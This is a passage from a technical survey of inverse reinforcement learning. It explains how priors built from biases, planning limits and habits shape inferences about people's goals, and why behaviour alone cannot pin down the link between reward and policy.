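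The main weakness is that someone has to supply the bounds. In the commuter example, suppose that A really earns one unit more than B. The first commuter then loses a sixth of a unit a morning, so her stated bound of 0.1 is false. That bound limits A's advantage to 0.6, which rules out the true reward whatever the other commuters do. Assuming perfect choice has the same problem, with a bound of zero. An exponential prior on ε avoids this problem because it gives some probability to every possible loss. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds when the right ones are unknown, then tightening them gradually while checking how well the learned reward performs.

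### Ranking a policy against random ones

An observer can also judge a policy by how hard it would be to match by chance, which removes the need for a tolerance in units of reward. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define a measure of this kind as part of a theory of agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical world. They draw policies at random from a baseline distribution ξ and find the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent's own. The agent's score is

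g = −log Pr_{π′∼ξ}[π′ does at least as well as π].

With base-2 logarithms, a score of 10 means that about one random policy in a thousand does as well. In their theory, a policy does well if it has a low loss under a cautious kind of average over hypotheses about the world, but for the commuter, ordinary expected reward is enough.

*PreDCA*, another writer's summary of a talk by Vanessa Kosoy, turns the score into a way of inferring goals:

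P(r | π) ∝ 2^(−K(r)) / Pr_{π′∼ξ}[π′ does at least as well as π under r].

K(r) is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward r. A penalty on K(r) is needed because any behaviour is optimal under a reward made to fit it. For example, a table scores extremely well under a reward for being exactly that table, but a reward that describes the table in full detail takes a very long program to compute.

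Suppose the baseline makes every probability of taking A equally likely, and "A is better" and "B is better" are equally simple. If the commuter takes A five times in six, then one in six random policies does at least as well as hers if A is better, and five in six do if B is better. The odds that A is better are therefore 5 to 1. If she takes A on 99 mornings in 100, the odds are 99 to 1, and they grow without limit as she gets closer to always taking A.

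Because the formula uses only ranks, doubling every reward doesn't change the result, and the observer doesn't have to choose β or a prior on ε. The formula also can't distinguish a route that is a minute longer from one that is an hour longer, since random policies rank the same way in both cases. The choice of baseline now determines much of what the tolerance determined before.

The ranking treats indifference in the opposite way from the policy-optimality prior. If she doesn't care which route she takes, every random policy does as well as hers, so a flat reward gets a weight of 1 before the simplicity penalty, the lowest possible. "A is better" gets 6, and "B is better" gets 1.2, slightly more than indifference, even though she usually takes A. A flat reward is very simple to describe, so the simplicity penalty partly offsets its low weight.

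With a continuum of policies, as in this example, the formula does not correspond to any prior over policies. It weights each policy by one divided by the fraction of policies that do at least as well, and these weights add up to infinity near the best policy, so they cannot be normalised into probabilities. With a finite set of policies, the total is finite, and the formula describes a person whose probability of having a policy is inversely proportional to its rank. That person would be twice as likely to have the best policy as the second best, however small the difference between them.

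## Priors built from specific biases, planning limits and habits

The priors described so far assign a probability to a mistake without explaining why it happens. A commuter who takes the slow route every day may have misread a map, like the bakery on the way, or never have thought about it. All three explanations predict the same route tomorrow, but the cause matters when circumstances change. For example, if the bakery closes, only a commuter who chose the route for the bakery will switch.

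An observer with a theory about why a person acts imperfectly can build it into the prior. He chooses a few psychological parameters θ, such as how steeply the person discounts the future or how many steps she plans ahead, and a planning model that turns a reward and a value of θ into a policy. A prior over θ then gives a prior over policies, and the observer computes the marginal likelihood by averaging over θ, as he did over β when the noise level was unknown.

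Because the person has the same θ everywhere, a mistake in one place changes the forecast in others, even for unrelated decisions. The Boltzmann policy distribution treats such decisions as independent.

### Giving in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), use this recipe for people who make plans and later abandon them. Their model of such people is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward that is t minutes away counts for only

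1 / (1 + kt)

of its full value. The parameter k sets how impatient the person is. With ordinary exponential discounting, the passage of time never changes which of two rewards she prefers. With hyperbolic discounting, it can.

Suppose a woman sets out for lunch with k = 1. The numbers are invented, but the situation resembles one that Evans and colleagues use.

| Destination | Minutes away | Reward | Value when she sets out |
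|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shop near home | 3 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Doughnut shop on the main road | 5 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Café, by the main road | 8 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Café, by the back road | 10 | 30 | 2.7 |

She prefers the café, and the main road is the quickest way there. A minute before she reaches the doughnut shop on that road, she still values the café more, at 6 compared with 5 for the doughnut. At the shop door, she values the doughnut at 10 and the café, three minutes further on, at 7.5, so she goes in.

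A *naive* person doesn't foresee this and takes the main road. A *sophisticated* person knows that if she takes the main road she will end up with the doughnut, which is worth 1.7 to her now, so she takes the back road to the café, which is worth 2.7. If k were 0.1, she could safely take the main road, because the café would still be worth 23 at the shop door.

Suppose the observer sees her stop at the doughnut shop on the main road. Beforehand, he thought it equally likely that she values the café at 30 and a doughnut at 10, or the reverse. He also thought her equally likely to be naive, sophisticated or consistent. For each combination of values and type, he gave a 2 per cent chance to each of the three outcomes in the table that such a person would not choose. Someone who values doughnuts more would choose the shop near home, so she has a 2 per cent chance of ending up at the one on the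 main road. For someone who prefers the café, the chance is 33 per cent, because a naive person with that preference usually ends up there. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 that she prefers the café, although she ate a doughnut.

A softmax observer would conclude the opposite, that she prefers doughnuts, because a doughnut lover who stops at the further shop loses only two minutes, while a café lover who stops there loses most of her reward. The observer who allowed for naivety also expects her to give in to temptation at other shops, where he has never seen her.

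A prior on k can leave open whether the person shows the bias. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022), a machine works with a simulated person whose k it doesn't know. She took a time-inconsistent path when k was 2 or more, but when k was 0.5 or less, her discount curve was so flat that she agreed with the machine's exponential planner.

The paper also describes a shortcut for computing hyperbolic values, which is to average the values from planners that discount exponentially. Averaging the exponential discount λᵗ over all λ between 0 and 1, with weights (1/k)λ^(1/k − 1), gives exactly the hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + kt). The paper applies this shortcut to optimal values, but in general it is exact only if the policy is the same for every λ, and each λ can have a different optimal policy.

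Evans and colleagues also asked human subjects to infer preferences from the same choices they gave the model. As in the model's inferences, the subjects explained some choices by systematic deviations from optimal behaviour, and seemed to allow for these when judging what the person preferred. This is evidence that the model resembles how people interpret each other, but it doesn't show how often people behave as the model predicts.

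### False beliefs

Evans and colleagues treat false beliefs in a similar way. The person has a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses what looks best given that distribution. Her initial beliefs may be wrong, and the observer has a prior over them.

In the two-route example, suppose that one commuter in ten mistakenly thinks the worse route is better. Every commuter follows the softmax rule with a scaled gap of 4, applied to what she believes. If the observer knows that B is better, the probability he gives to her taking A is 0.11 on the first morning, 0.85 after she has taken A once, and 0.98 after she has taken it four times. These forecasts adapt faster than those of the Boltzmann policy distribution, because only two kinds of commuter are possible and the observer can nearly always tell them apart after a single walk.

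If the observer doesn't know which route is better, seeing the commuter take A on four mornings gives odds of 9 to 1 that A is better. More mornings don't change the odds, because someone who prefers A and someone who is wrong about B behave identically. The odds are just the ratio of informed to misinformed commuters in the observer's prior, so they would be 99 to 1 if he had assumed that one commuter in a hundred was misinformed.

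A change in circumstances can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that roadworks close route A for a day, so she has to try B. When A reopens, she will keep using B if she had misjudged it, but go back to A if she really prefers it. The observer can learn more from one such disruption than from years of ordinary mornings, provided that his model describes how she learns.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives an example of different biases leading to the same behaviour. A doctor has to decide whether a patient is ill. Half of the patients are ill, and each test is right 70 per cent of the time. A correct diagnosis adds 10 to the doctor's payoff, a wrong one subtracts 36, and each test subtracts 1. An unbiased doctor waits for three positive tests in a row, which make the probability of illness 93 per cent. One biased doctor stops after two because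 she overestimates how much the tests reveal. Another also stops after two because, although she interprets the tests correctly, she needs less evidence to commit to a diagnosis.

Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning attributes both doctors' behaviour to their goals. It infers that the first doctor considers a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as bad as a correct one is good, and the second 2.6 times, when the true figure is 3.6 for both. The method of Jarrett and colleagues has a separate parameter for each bias and correctly distinguished the two doctors. However, they gave it 1,000 simulated records and the true reward, so it didn't have to infer the goals and the biases together.

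They also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study, where clinicians had to decide whether to order a brain scan. Clinicians appeared less optimistic about patients over 75, women, and carriers of a gene that raises the risk of dementia, which is consistent with medical knowledge about these groups. But these estimates depend on an assumed reward of −1 for a scan and +2.5 once the clinician was at least 90 per cent certain. If some clinicians value certainty more than this, their preference will appear in the estimates as a bias.

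A person with a known bias can be easier to understand than a rational one. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid with a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from her move which one she values more. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is optimistic can tell.

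### Plans that stop too soon

People with correct beliefs and consistent preferences still make mistakes if they don't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), model a person as someone who searches for a plan with limited effort, carries out what she has found, and then searches again from wherever she is. In outline, the probability of her actions is

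P(actions | goal) = Σ P(effort) × P(plan | effort, goal) × P(actions | plan),

where the sum runs over every amount of effort and every plan.

Suppose a woman walks five blocks down a street, finds it is a dead end, and walks back. Each block into the dead end wastes two minutes, one going in and one coming out. With β at 1 per minute and one better option at each step, the softmax chance of a single wrong step is 12 per cent. The chance of five in a row is about 1 in 42,000, so an observer who assumes softmax choices would start to think she wanted something at the end of that street. If people instead stop planning too early on one trip in five, and then follow the plan they have, the whole detour has a probability of about one in five, because all five steps follow from one planning mistake.

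Calculating this sum exactly would require planning the whole trip for every possible goal and every amount of effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this with a program that keeps a limited set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each action, the program gives more weight to guesses whose plans predicted it. It extends a plan only when new actions require it, as the model assumes the person does. In their experiments, the method inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, including from records with backtracking and irreversible failures. It requires a symbolic description of the task, with explicit rules for what each action does, which are easy to write for keys and locked doors but harder for a crowded street.

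### Foresight that varies with the situation

How far ahead someone plans may also depend on the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite laboratory evidence that people plan less deeply under time pressure and stop exploring a line of action when it starts with a large loss. They also note that a ten-step horizon predicted routes at least as well as an infinite one in the Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues.

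Their model has several policies π^h, which share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps h. In each state, the person mixes them:

π(a|s) = Σ_h p(h|s) × π^h(a|s).

Suppose turning right leads through two pleasant blocks worth 1 each and then a third worth −3, while going straight is worth 0. Someone who looks two blocks ahead expects a total of 2 and turns right, while someone who looks three blocks ahead expects −1 and goes straight. A person who looks only two blocks ahead on 80 per cent of her hurried walks will turn right on 80 per cent of them. The actual model is less abrupt because each policy also has a learned estimate of what lies beyond its horizon.

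Unlike most work in this field, the study used recordings of real people. In one task, 52 participants crossed a simulated road on foot, and in the other, 47 participants overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's action in episodes not used to train the model.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
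| Standard method, unlimited horizon | 55% | 63% |
| One limited horizon | 61% | 65% |
| Several horizons, with a mixture fixed for each episode | 62% | 68% |
| Several horizons, with a mixture that depends on the state | 65% | 72% |
| Behaviour cloning, with no reward | 69% | 79% |

The second and third rows help separate the sources of the improvement. On the crossing task, most of the improvement came from limiting the horizon at all. On the overtaking task, letting the mixture depend on the state helped most.

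The predicted action probabilities were still poor. Each task has five actions, so giving each equal probability yields a cross-entropy of 1.61 (lower is better). The state-dependent model scored 1.58 on the crossing task and 1.51 on the overtaking task, barely better than that baseline. Its most probable action was often right, but when that action was wrong, the model had given it far too much probability. The standard method did much worse, scoring 15.7 and 4.4.

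Behaviour cloning predicted people better, so the main reason to use a planning model would be to learn the reward. The limited horizon seems to have made little difference to the rewards learned. Rewards from the new method and the standard one correlated at about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the overtaking task. Repeated runs of the new method correlated with each other only slightly more, at 0.80 and 0.87. The participants' true rewards are unknown, so neither method's rewards could be checked for accuracy.

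Kim, Jeong and colleagues also compared the inferred planning horizons with questionnaire results. More impulsive drivers extended their horizon more when another car was close ahead. More impulsive pedestrians tended to shorten theirs near traffic, but this result was not statistically significant. The measure for drivers also varied a lot between training runs. It is too early to treat the inferred horizon as a fact about someone's mind.

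### Overlooking the ice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, consider people who plan well but leave things out. At the start of a trip, a driver notices some set of objects C, such as the parked cars but not the ice, and then drives as if nothing else existed. The probability of a set is

P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C)).

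The first term is the value she would actually get by using this simplified picture to drive. The second subtracts one unit of effort for each object she attends to. The last is her bias, which adds a fixed amount for every object of a given type. A driver from a warm place might have a bias of −10 for ice.

Suppose noticing one ice patch would save her 15 points, because she could slide from it into a parked car. Subtracting 1 for effort and 10 for her bias leaves a net gain of 4, so she notices it 98 per cent of the time. Noticing another patch, with nothing nearby to hit, would save her only 2 points. With the same effort and bias, the net gain is −9, so she notices that patch only about once in 8,000 trips.

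Banerjee and colleagues get the probability of a whole trip by again multiplying the probabilities of its actions under each possible set, then averaging over the sets. They multiply before averaging because a driver who has overlooked the ice overlooks it for the whole trip.

They then tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could reproduce such a driver by adjusting her goals. They simulated 100 trips on a small grid by a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice. The observer knew the penalties for hitting cones and cars and could adjust a bonus for driving on ice between cones, the inverse temperature, the rate of random actions, and the discount rate. The best-fitting model was much noisier than the biased driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The biased driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted model crossed the first and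 mostly avoided the second.

This shows that a few plausible adjustments to the reward can't stand in for limited attention. An observer who could choose a separate reward for every action in every state could still match the driver's action probabilities by working backwards from them. But he would then infer that she likes particular patches of ice, which would be useless on the next road.

The method could also recover the biases of simulated drivers. In tests with 1,000 drivers on the grid, it estimated the biases about ice and cones well, but not the bias about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers notice the cars almost regardless of their bias, so their behaviour gives little evidence of that bias. In a more realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes taken from recordings of real roads, 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three biases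 about the movement of other vehicles.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated biases only for simulated drivers that followed the model exactly, and the observer knew the reward in every test. They list using human data and inferring rewards and biases jointly as next steps. They also want to let attention change during a trip, since a driver who skids once will presumably start looking for ice.

### Habit as a default policy

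A habit needs no false belief or faulty plan. One can model it as a *default policy*, which describes what the person does when nothing is at stake. The reward then shifts her away from it:

π(a|s) = default(a|s) × exp(β Q(s, a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Jarrett and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that it takes effort to depart from the default. The person maximises her reward minus a penalty, which is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her policy and the default. Q includes the penalties that she expects to pay later. If the default is uniform, the rule reduces to the maximum-causal-entropy model.

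The reward multiplies the commuter's default odds of taking A by e⁴ if A is better and divides them by e⁴ if B is better. If B is better and she takes A 95 per cent of the time by default, she will take it on 26 per cent of mornings. If her default is 99.9 per cent, she will take it on 95 per cent of mornings. A strong enough habit can therefore make her usually take the worse route, which a softmax rule with a positive β does not allow.

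The observer doesn't know her habits, so he needs a prior on defaults. Suppose she is equally likely to have a 99.9 per cent default for A, a 99.9 per cent default for B, or no habit. If he knows that B is better, he initially gives her a 0.32 probability of taking A, which rises to 0.95 after she has taken A on four mornings. If he doesn't know which route is better, those four mornings give odds of only 2.4 to 1 that A is better. Each further morning on A multiplies the odds by only about 1.05, because with a habit this strong her choices depend very little on her preference.

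The default has to come from somewhere other than the record the observer is trying to explain. If he could choose it to fit that record, he could explain any behaviour without mentioning goals. Jarrett and colleagues suggest a baseline such as clinical guidelines, but their experiments used a uniform default, so they didn't test the formula as a model of habit.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) learns the default from people instead. Its method, piKL, trains a network to imitate human players, then searches for better moves with a penalty for departing from the network's predictions. Jacob, Wu and colleagues applied versions of it to chess, Go, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi. According to *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), piKL at some settings of the penalty predicted human moves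 at least as well as pure imitation, while playing much more strongly.

That later work also turns piKL into a prior over policies. It draws a different penalty for each simulated player, with a small penalty representing an expert and a large one an average player. It then uses their games to train a single model of human play. The default stays the same throughout, which stops the simulated players from drifting from human conventions.

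A learned default, however, reflects people's goals as well as their habits. If most commuters take route A because it is faster, a policy trained to imitate them will favour A too. An observer who then multiplies this policy by exp(β Q) counts A's advantage twice. This may be harmless, or even helpful, for predicting strong players, but it is a problem for inferring one person's goals, because the default already includes what most people want.

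Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, model a person who follows her default with probability ν and otherwise follows a softmax policy, so habit and choice are added rather than multiplied. Suppose ν is 0.3 and her habit is always to take A. If B is better by a scaled gap of 4, she takes A on 31 per cent of mornings. If the gap is 40, she still takes it on 30 per cent. In the multiplicative model with a 99.9 per cent default to A, she would almost never take A at a gap of 40.

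The additive form suits someone who acts on autopilot without noticing the stakes, while the multiplicative form suits someone who notices them but finds it an effort to change. Heitzig and Potham chose their form mainly to give a robot the right incentives towards humans with limited rationality, and they don't test it on people.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

*AssistanceZero* contains an unusually direct comparison of such models. Its assistant helps a person build a house in the game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what she does. There are about 10^400 possible plans. Training the assistant requires a simulated person, and the project compared eight of them.

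Two of the models learned to build houses by reinforcement learning, without human data. One used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero, which combines learning with search. Three more were behaviour-cloning models trained on 18 recorded games by five people. One used the games in which the person built alone, one used the games in which an experienced human player helped, and one used both. The last three were made by applying piKL to these cloned models.

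The first test measured how well each model predicted real players' actions, and the second measured how quickly it could build houses by itself. The table gives the cross-entropy on games people played alone and the share of a house each model completed in ten minutes.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
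| Cloned from games alone | 2.11 | 30% |
| Cloned from games with help | 2.13 | 40% |
| Cloned from both | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, from games alone | 2.18 | 66% |
| piKL, from games with help | 2.25 | 74% |
| piKL, from both | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two models without human data built too fast and predicted people badly. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, and guessing evenly among 20,000 would score 9.9, so the PPO model did worse than chance. This suggests its β was much too high for these players, as in Laidlaw and Dragan's Overcooked tests, and a better β might have narrowed the gap. The cloned models predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they built far too slowly. The piKL models predicted slightly less well but built at nearly the human pace.

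For the third test, the project trained one assistant with each of the eight human models, then paired every assistant with every model for 100 games per pair. The assistants trained with piKL models did best, getting more of the house built with less work by the simulated person. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. A cloned model had the best cross-entropy but did not produce the best assistant, so how well a model predicts the next action is an imperfect guide to how useful it is for inferring goals.

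The strength of the default also mattered. When the project kept the piKL player closer to the cloned policy, its cross-entropy fell from 1.98 to 1.91, but it completed only 65 per cent of a house in ten minutes. With a weaker default, it completed 82 per cent, but its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. The project used a setting between these two because it came close to people on both measures.

Memory also improved the predictions. Removing it raised the best cloned model's cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.13. Like the transformer in the Overcooked tests, a network with memory can adapt to the individual player.

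Sixteen people built houses with the assistant trained on the best piKL model. They needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone, and rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the human helper. This is good evidence that a default-policy model can help infer real people's goals, at least when the goal is a house. But no participant worked with an assistant trained on any of the other seven models, so the ranking of the models depends on simulated partners, three of which were piKL models.

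### Learning the planner from data

All of these models require someone to decide in advance how people go wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn this from data instead in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network to act as the person's planner, which takes a task and a reward and outputs a policy. If the network learns to turn rewards into the same flawed policies as the person, the observer can search for the reward that makes it reproduce her behaviour. Her biases are then part of the planner, so they should not distort the inferred reward.

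They tried two ways of training the planner. The first trains it on tasks where the observer already knows the reward, then keeps it fixed while inferring rewards for new tasks. The second needs no known rewards. It starts with a planner trained to imitate an optimal one, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they explain the behaviour. The starting point matters because behaviour alone can't distinguish a person who perfectly pursues a goal from one who perfectly avoids the opposite goal.

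The demonstrators in the gridworlds were simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. On average across the biases, both versions inferred rewards better than methods that assumed optimal or Boltzmann-rational behaviour. For most biases, they did about as well as whichever assumption suited the demonstrator better. The second version sometimes beat the first, although it had less information.

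However, the network was only an approximate planner, and using it in place of an exact planner reduced accuracy by far more than learning the biases increased it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need a compromise between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the loss in accuracy may now be smaller. Even with a better network, the method would still need either known rewards or an assumption that people are nearly optimal.

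### Errors that nobody listed

A short list of biases gives precise predictions when it includes the right one. The observer who knew about naive discounting needed to see only one lunch to work out what the woman preferred and where she would slip next. An observer with a Boltzmann policy distribution would have needed to see many lunches, and would have learned nothing about what she would do on other streets.

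A prior built from specific biases can mislead the observer when it omits the actual cause of the behaviour. Suppose he has modelled temptation and short planning, but neither applies to the two routes, and he has not thought of habits or false beliefs. Every commuter in his prior then follows the softmax rule with a scaled gap of 4. After four mornings on A, he is back to odds of 8.9 million to one that A is better. If he already knows that B is better, he is back to a probability of 0.018 that the commuter will take A on day five. Adding more parameters for temptation would not help, because temptation does not affect this choice.

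He can protect himself by reserving a little probability for causes he hasn't thought of. Suppose he gives 99 per cent to his listed biases and 1 per cent to a catch-all in which every probability of taking A is equally likely. If B is better, four mornings on A now have a probability of about 0.002, almost all from the catch-all. The odds that A is better fall from 8.9 million:1 to about 460:1, and the forecast for A on day five if B is better rises from 0.018 to 0.83.

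If he had set aside only 0.1 per cent in reserve, the forecast would still be 0.83, but the odds would be about 4,600 to one. Four mornings are enough to correct his prediction of what she will do, even if he started out almost certain that his list was complete, but his conclusion about what she wants still depends on how complete he thought the list was.

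## When the prior is wrong, and what behaviour cannot settle

Every prior over policies has a similar weakness, because it links behaviour to rewards that nobody can observe. We can sometimes detect a wrong link because it makes the prior predict behaviour badly, but some wrong priors predict behaviour perfectly.

### Many goals behind one policy

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as a pair: a reward R and a *planner* p, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skills and biases. The paper assumes that an observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, and so can predict everything the person will do. The observer only has to find the pair (p, R) that produced the policy, so that p(R) = π.

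No reward can be ruled out in this way, because a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is fits every reward. Mindermann and Armstrong construct three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy. The table applies them to a commuter who always takes route A.

| Planner | Reward | Resulting account of the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She takes A but wants nothing |
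| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |

These are extreme versions of priors that researchers use. The observer who used independent Dirichlet distributions never learned anything about goals because those distributions amount to assuming that the person is indifferent. The greedy planner corresponds to the assumption that people never err, and the anti-greedy planner corresponds to a softmax rule with a very large negative β.

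If a planner p and a reward R produce the policy, then the reward −R also produces it when paired with a planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative.

This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless, and an observer can resolve many other ambiguities by watching the person in different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer choose the environment for each demonstration, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. But a pair and its mirror image produce the same policy in every environment, so no choice of environment can separate them.

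The possible loss is large. Suppose a machine chooses the commuter's route for her, and each route's reward lies between −1 and 1. The wrong choice can lose her 2 units a morning. By tossing a coin, the machine can reduce the worst-case average loss to 1 unit, but it can't guarantee better without assuming something about her planner. The general result, which Mindermann and Armstrong take from earlier work on corrupted rewards, is that whatever policy the machine follows, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

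### Why simplicity does not single out the true goal

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it, and argue that preferring simpler pairs leads the observer to the wrong ones.

Any program that describes a planner and a reward becomes a program for the policy with a short added instruction to apply the planner to the reward. A pair that fits the policy therefore can't have a much shorter description than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, such as a search for the largest number in a list, so all three are about as short as any fitting pair can be.

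A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. Mindermann and Armstrong use the example of anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

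The policy alone doesn't determine these details, because people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong cite differences in how Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour. They also cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a realistic pair needs even 20 more bits than one in the table, a prior that halves with each extra bit makes the realistic pair about a million times less probable.

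Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the degenerate pairs are short, provided that the programming language is reasonable. (One could design a language in which the true pair has a one-letter name.) They only conjecture that realistic pairs are longer. But the mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false. A search for the smallest number takes about as much code as a search for the largest, so simplicity gives the observer almost no reason to prefer a person's true reward to its opposite.

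### Two observers who can never settle their disagreement

Choosing a prior over policies means choosing, at least implicitly, how probable different planners are, because P(π | r) is the sum of the probabilities of all the planners that turn r into π.

Suppose one observer uses the Boltzmann policy distribution with α = 1 and a scaled gap of 4, and another uses its mirror image, P′(π | r) = P(π | −r). Both start out thinking the two routes are equally likely to be the better one. After four mornings on A, the first observer gives odds of 13 to 1 that A is better, and the second gives the same odds for B. Both gave those four mornings the same probability in advance, and they make the same forecasts for every later morning, so nobody could tell from any record of her walks which of them is right about what she wants.

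Behaviour alone therefore cannot test the link between reward and policy, even when a prior predicts that behaviour well. Laidlaw and Dragan could test the link in their experiments because they assumed that the Overcooked players wanted to deliver soup. Under that assumption, the mirror-image prior predicts that players will avoid delivering soup, and the recordings refute this prediction.

### Assumptions that can close the gap

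People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Since they face the same ambiguity as any other observer, they must share assumptions that go beyond observation and simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a small set that would let an observer infer the rest from data.

The observer can discard the mirror-image account by assuming only that the commuter does better than chance on average. A softmax rule with a positive β makes the much stronger assumption that she is more likely to take the better option in every state. This also resolves the ambiguity, but it rules out a firm habit of taking the worse route, so it can introduce an error if she has one.

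The observer can't avoid the choice by asking the person which of her actions were mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with details as trivial as question order, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. They also consider treating biases as the best use of limited mental resources in the environment where humans evolved. This could supply a prior on planners, but it assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, and Mindermann and Armstrong reject that assumption.

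A more practical solution is to calibrate the prior on tasks where the observer knows the goal. Suppose he knows the commuter has to catch a train, and route B is better by a scaled gap of 4. If she takes B, her choice is 54.6 times as probable under the softmax rule as under its mirror image, and a second such morning raises the ratio to 2,981 to 1. The observer can then use the calibrated prior on mornings when he doesn't know her goal. Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β this way, and Shah and colleagues did the same for one version of their learned planner.

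Calibration requires knowing people's goals, and *Human irrationality* raises the difficulty of doing so. If researchers ask people to report their rewards, biases may affect the reports as well as the behaviour, and researchers with a wrong theory of those biases would misinterpret both. Giving people a goal avoids the need for reports, but a bored participant may care more about finishing early than about earning points.

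The person must also make the same kinds of mistakes in the new task as in the old one. She may be careful about catching trains but careless about choosing lunch. The assumption that her mistakes carry over is more plausible when the tasks are similar, but the observer can check it only in tasks where he learns her goal.

### Why a wrong β does little harm to a complete policy

An observer who has settled the direction of the link will still get some details wrong. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model of behaviour leads to a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error can ruin the inference. In the second case, they warn, the problem may be insurmountable in practice, because no realistic model of people will be free of error. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's policy can depart from each standard model before the inferences become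 faulty. They do this under a strict criterion, which requires the inferred reward to be equivalent to the true one, and under another that measures the distance between the two.

A wrong β is among the milder errors because, under the softmax rule, it is equivalent to rescaling the reward. An observer who assumes twice the commuter's true β will conclude that the better route saves five minutes instead of ten, but will still recommend it.

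Villin and colleagues use this equivalence to bound the damage. They judge an inferred reward by letting a softmax learner pursue it, with a bonus for randomness. The learner ranks the policies correctly but randomises too much or too little. As long as the mismatch is small, the loss is at most

(true β / assumed β − 1)² × a constant that depends on the task.

Halving the mismatch therefore divides the bound by four. If the commuter's β is 10 per cent above the assumed value, the bound is about 0.003, on a scale where the routes differ by 4. More demonstrations don't remove this loss, because the observer's model already fits them perfectly. A learner that always took the best action under the rescaled reward would lose nothing.

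This reassurance depends on having enough data to determine the policy. With only a few choices, a β that is too high makes the observer overconfident, as the earlier tests with noisy people showed. It also requires the person to have the same β in everything she does. Suppose the woman's options differ in value by 2 units at the church and by 4 at the bank, but her β is 2 at the church and 0.5 at the bank, where she is on the phone. Her scaled gaps are then 4 and 2. An observer who assumes a single β will conclude that the choice at the church matters twice as much to her as the choice at the bank, when the reverse is true.

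### Wrong discounting and wrong dynamics

An observer who is wrong about how a person discounts the future can get her preferences backwards. Suppose a bakery is one minute away and a café is five minutes away. She values the bakery at 10 and the café at 14, and each minute of delay reduces the value by 10 per cent. The trip to the bakery is then worth 9.0 and the trip to the café 8.3, so she goes to the bakery more often. An observer who assumes that she doesn't discount can match her choices exactly by concluding that she values the bakery 0.7 more than the café, so watching her make the same choice again won't correct him. If the café opens a branch next to the bakery, he will still direct her to the bakery, although she would prefer the café.

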